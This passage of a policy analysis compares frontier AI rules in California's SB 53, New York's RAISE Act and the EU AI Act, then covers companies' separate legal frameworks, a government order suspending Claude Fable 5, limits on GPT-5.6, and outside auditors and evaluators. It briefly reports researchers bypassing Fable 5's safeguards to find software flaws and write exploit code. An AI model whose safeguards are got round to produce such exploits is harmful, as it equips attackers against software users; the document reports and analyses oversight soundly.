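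Other parts of SB 53 make violations easier to discover. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. They may not retaliate when employees responsible for assessing the risk of serious incidents report a violation or a serious danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

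New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version, *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of California's SB 53, including the 30-day rule. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office that can add reporting requirements. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the first version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

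The RAISE Act also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns the developer. Like a licence, the filing is a condition of operating, but it does not depend on whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, but the Act still applies to it.

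Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) set their own criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to keep developing or selling it, according to the summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu. This is closer to a pause rule than anything in the American laws, but the developer still decides how much risk is too much. The Code limits that freedom somewhat, because signatories accept that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art.

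The European Commission has had much stronger powers than either state since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

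| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| When the framework changes | Publish the text and reasons within 30 days | Publish the text and reasons within 30 days | Record and justify the change |
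| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine for breaking the rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Power to withdraw an unsafe model | None | None | Yes |

The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, is large enough to affect a launch decision. In the earlier example, Larkfield saved $1.5 billion by breaking its promise. If its turnover were $50 billion, the maximum fine would cancel that saving. But if Larkfield thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of paying the fine, the expected cost would be $150 million, and breaking the promise would still be cheaper.

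Christoph gives reasons to think the chance is low, at least at first. The unit that oversees the most advanced models is small, and few outside experts are qualified to test them. When the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

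### The companies' separate legal frameworks

The American laws make vague promises safer for developers than precise ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for legal purposes and kept a more detailed policy as a separate, voluntary document.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, whose group had accused several developers of breaking their own rules, calls the framework much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. She says it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. At the time, the pause commitment was in the voluntary policy but not in the framework. SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to justify dropping the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, though the company did publish its reasons.

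SB 53 still partly applies to Anthropic's voluntary policy, even though the policy is kept separate. The law bans developers from making any misleading statement about how they manage catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not lawfully pretend to follow the policy while ignoring it, though it could openly stop following it.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, three months after the Midas Project alleged that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex had violated SB 53. The document is OpenAI's official framework under that law and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

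| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Thresholds for hacking and biology | High and Critical | Tier 2 and Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| Safeguards at the lower threshold | Specific kinds, including protection against misaligned models in heavy internal use | Whatever is "appropriate" to make the risk acceptable |
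| Duty at the higher threshold | Halt development until the safeguards are specified | No explicit duty to halt development |
| Rule for release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Manipulation of people | Removed in April 2025 | Included, but with no settled thresholds |
| If a rival releases a dangerous model | Marginal-risk clause | No such clause |

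The legal framework is stricter than the voluntary one in some respects, since it covers smaller disasters and again includes manipulation. But it omits the two duties that critics could have accused OpenAI of breaking in 2026: the internal safeguards in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and the halt that should have applied to GPT-6 Astra. A prosecutor would now find it harder to bring either complaint under SB 53, but could argue that the voluntary framework still counts because OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices.

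The innocent explanation is legal prudence. SB 53 and the EU Code define severe risks differently from OpenAI's voluntary framework, and they use computing-power thresholds to determine which models they cover, which the framework does not. A company may also want to try demanding standards and correct them quickly without risking a lawsuit whenever one proves unworkable. If every experimental standard became legally binding, developers would probably publish fewer of them.

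The less flattering explanation is that the companies promise less in documents that can be enforced against them. Prudence doesn't explain why OpenAI's legal document omits safeguards the company already had, though it is a good reason to write a second document. By May 2026 OpenAI had been applying specific safeguards against biological misuse for ten months and against cyber misuse for more than three. It could have made those binding without new engineering work. Leaving them out kept OpenAI free to weaken them later. xAI did put numerical limits into the framework it wrote for SB 53, but removed them six months later.

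Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for a framework's contents. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. She agrees that policymakers should not write the technical rules. She prefers the model used in accounting, where an expert body writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees that body, and companies don't choose the rules for their own audits.

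### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

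The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the bypass made the model operable as a "cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

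Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. That supports its view, though the company ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order's remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

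Commerce cited two provisions of export control law. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had often used private letters of this kind to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

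The main legal difficulty is that Anthropic's model weights stay on its own or its partners' servers while users send questions and receive answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

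The Commerce Department could respond that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of the original's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough to make access an export. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before the government lifted it.

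The order took a leading model away from every customer after its release, which no voluntary framework had done. But it was a poor substitute for a capability trigger, because Commerce had not published a threshold or the safeguards that would satisfy it. Anthropic had spent months preparing its ASL-3 safeguards because it knew when its policy would require them. A developer can't prepare this way for a standard it learns about after launch.

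Secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the government was acting on the danger or punishing a company it disliked. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But it lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had fixed the reported weakness, as one would expect if the concern was genuine.

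Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear, technically grounded rules. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July.

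### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 for partners whose names it had shared with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer first.

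This was a request, so OpenAI could legally have refused. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary way for developers and the government to cooperate on releases. Refusing would still have been risky, because the same administration had shut down a rival's best models two weeks earlier. OpenAI gave no end date for the limits and said only that it planned to make the model generally available "in the coming weeks". It called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

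The request delayed sales to most customers even though no law backed it, while SB 53 cannot be used to delay sales at all. Developers probably pay more attention to how a government can affect a launch than to whether it acts through a statute.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

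The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, an auditor can mainly check whether a company follows its own rules, and Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass that check because its compliance framework is so easy to satisfy. The January standards could fix this if they require specific safeguards, but standards for internal controls may cover only how a company makes and records its decisions.

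Because the accord is voluntary, it gives auditors no legal power to stop a release. Financial auditors can't stop a company from trading either, but listed companies must file audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to approve them causes the company serious trouble. An AI auditor's objection would have a similar effect only if a law or a major customer required the auditor's approval before a launch.

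Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can see much more than an auditor who visits occasionally. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's four evaluators, announced in November, work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

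None of these evaluators can block a model. Anthropic's comparison with banks fails on this point, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only advise the company and publish its findings. Still, if an evaluator published a finding that a developer had skipped a safeguard it claimed to have in place, California's attorney general would have evidence of a misleading statement under SB 53, and the European Commission would have grounds to ask for the documents.
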